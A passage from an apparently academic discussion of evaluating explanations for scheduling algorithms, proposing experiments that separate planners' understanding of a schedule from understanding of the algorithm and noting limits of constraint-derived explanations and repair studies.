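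An experiment could then show planners one fixed schedule under three conditions: no comment, a comment that passed this test, and an equally fluent one that failed it. All the planners would see the same chart, take the same reading test, and predict what the model would do with a new set of jobs. If both comments improved the reading scores but only the accurate one improved the predictions, fluent prose would be helping planners understand the result without necessarily teaching them about the algorithm. The experiment should also include planted faults, because a convincing explanation of why job 3 comes first might discourage planners from checking whether job 2 will be late.

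Explanations that software derives from the constraints, such as the contrastive ones in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, are easier to verify. A program can check a claim such as "job 1 would be two hours late" by recalculating the finishing times. This shows that the claim is true of the schedule, but not that the scheduling algorithm evaluated the alternative in which job 1 is late.

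The same caution applies to studies of schedule repair such as *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*. A tool that points to a broken constraint can speed up a repair even if the participant learns nothing about the schedule or the program that made it. Linking faster or more valid repairs to result comprehensibility or algorithm comprehensibility therefore requires separate tests of what participants understood about the schedule and about the program. Repair speed and validity are still the right outcomes for a factory deciding whether to buy a tool that offers explanations.
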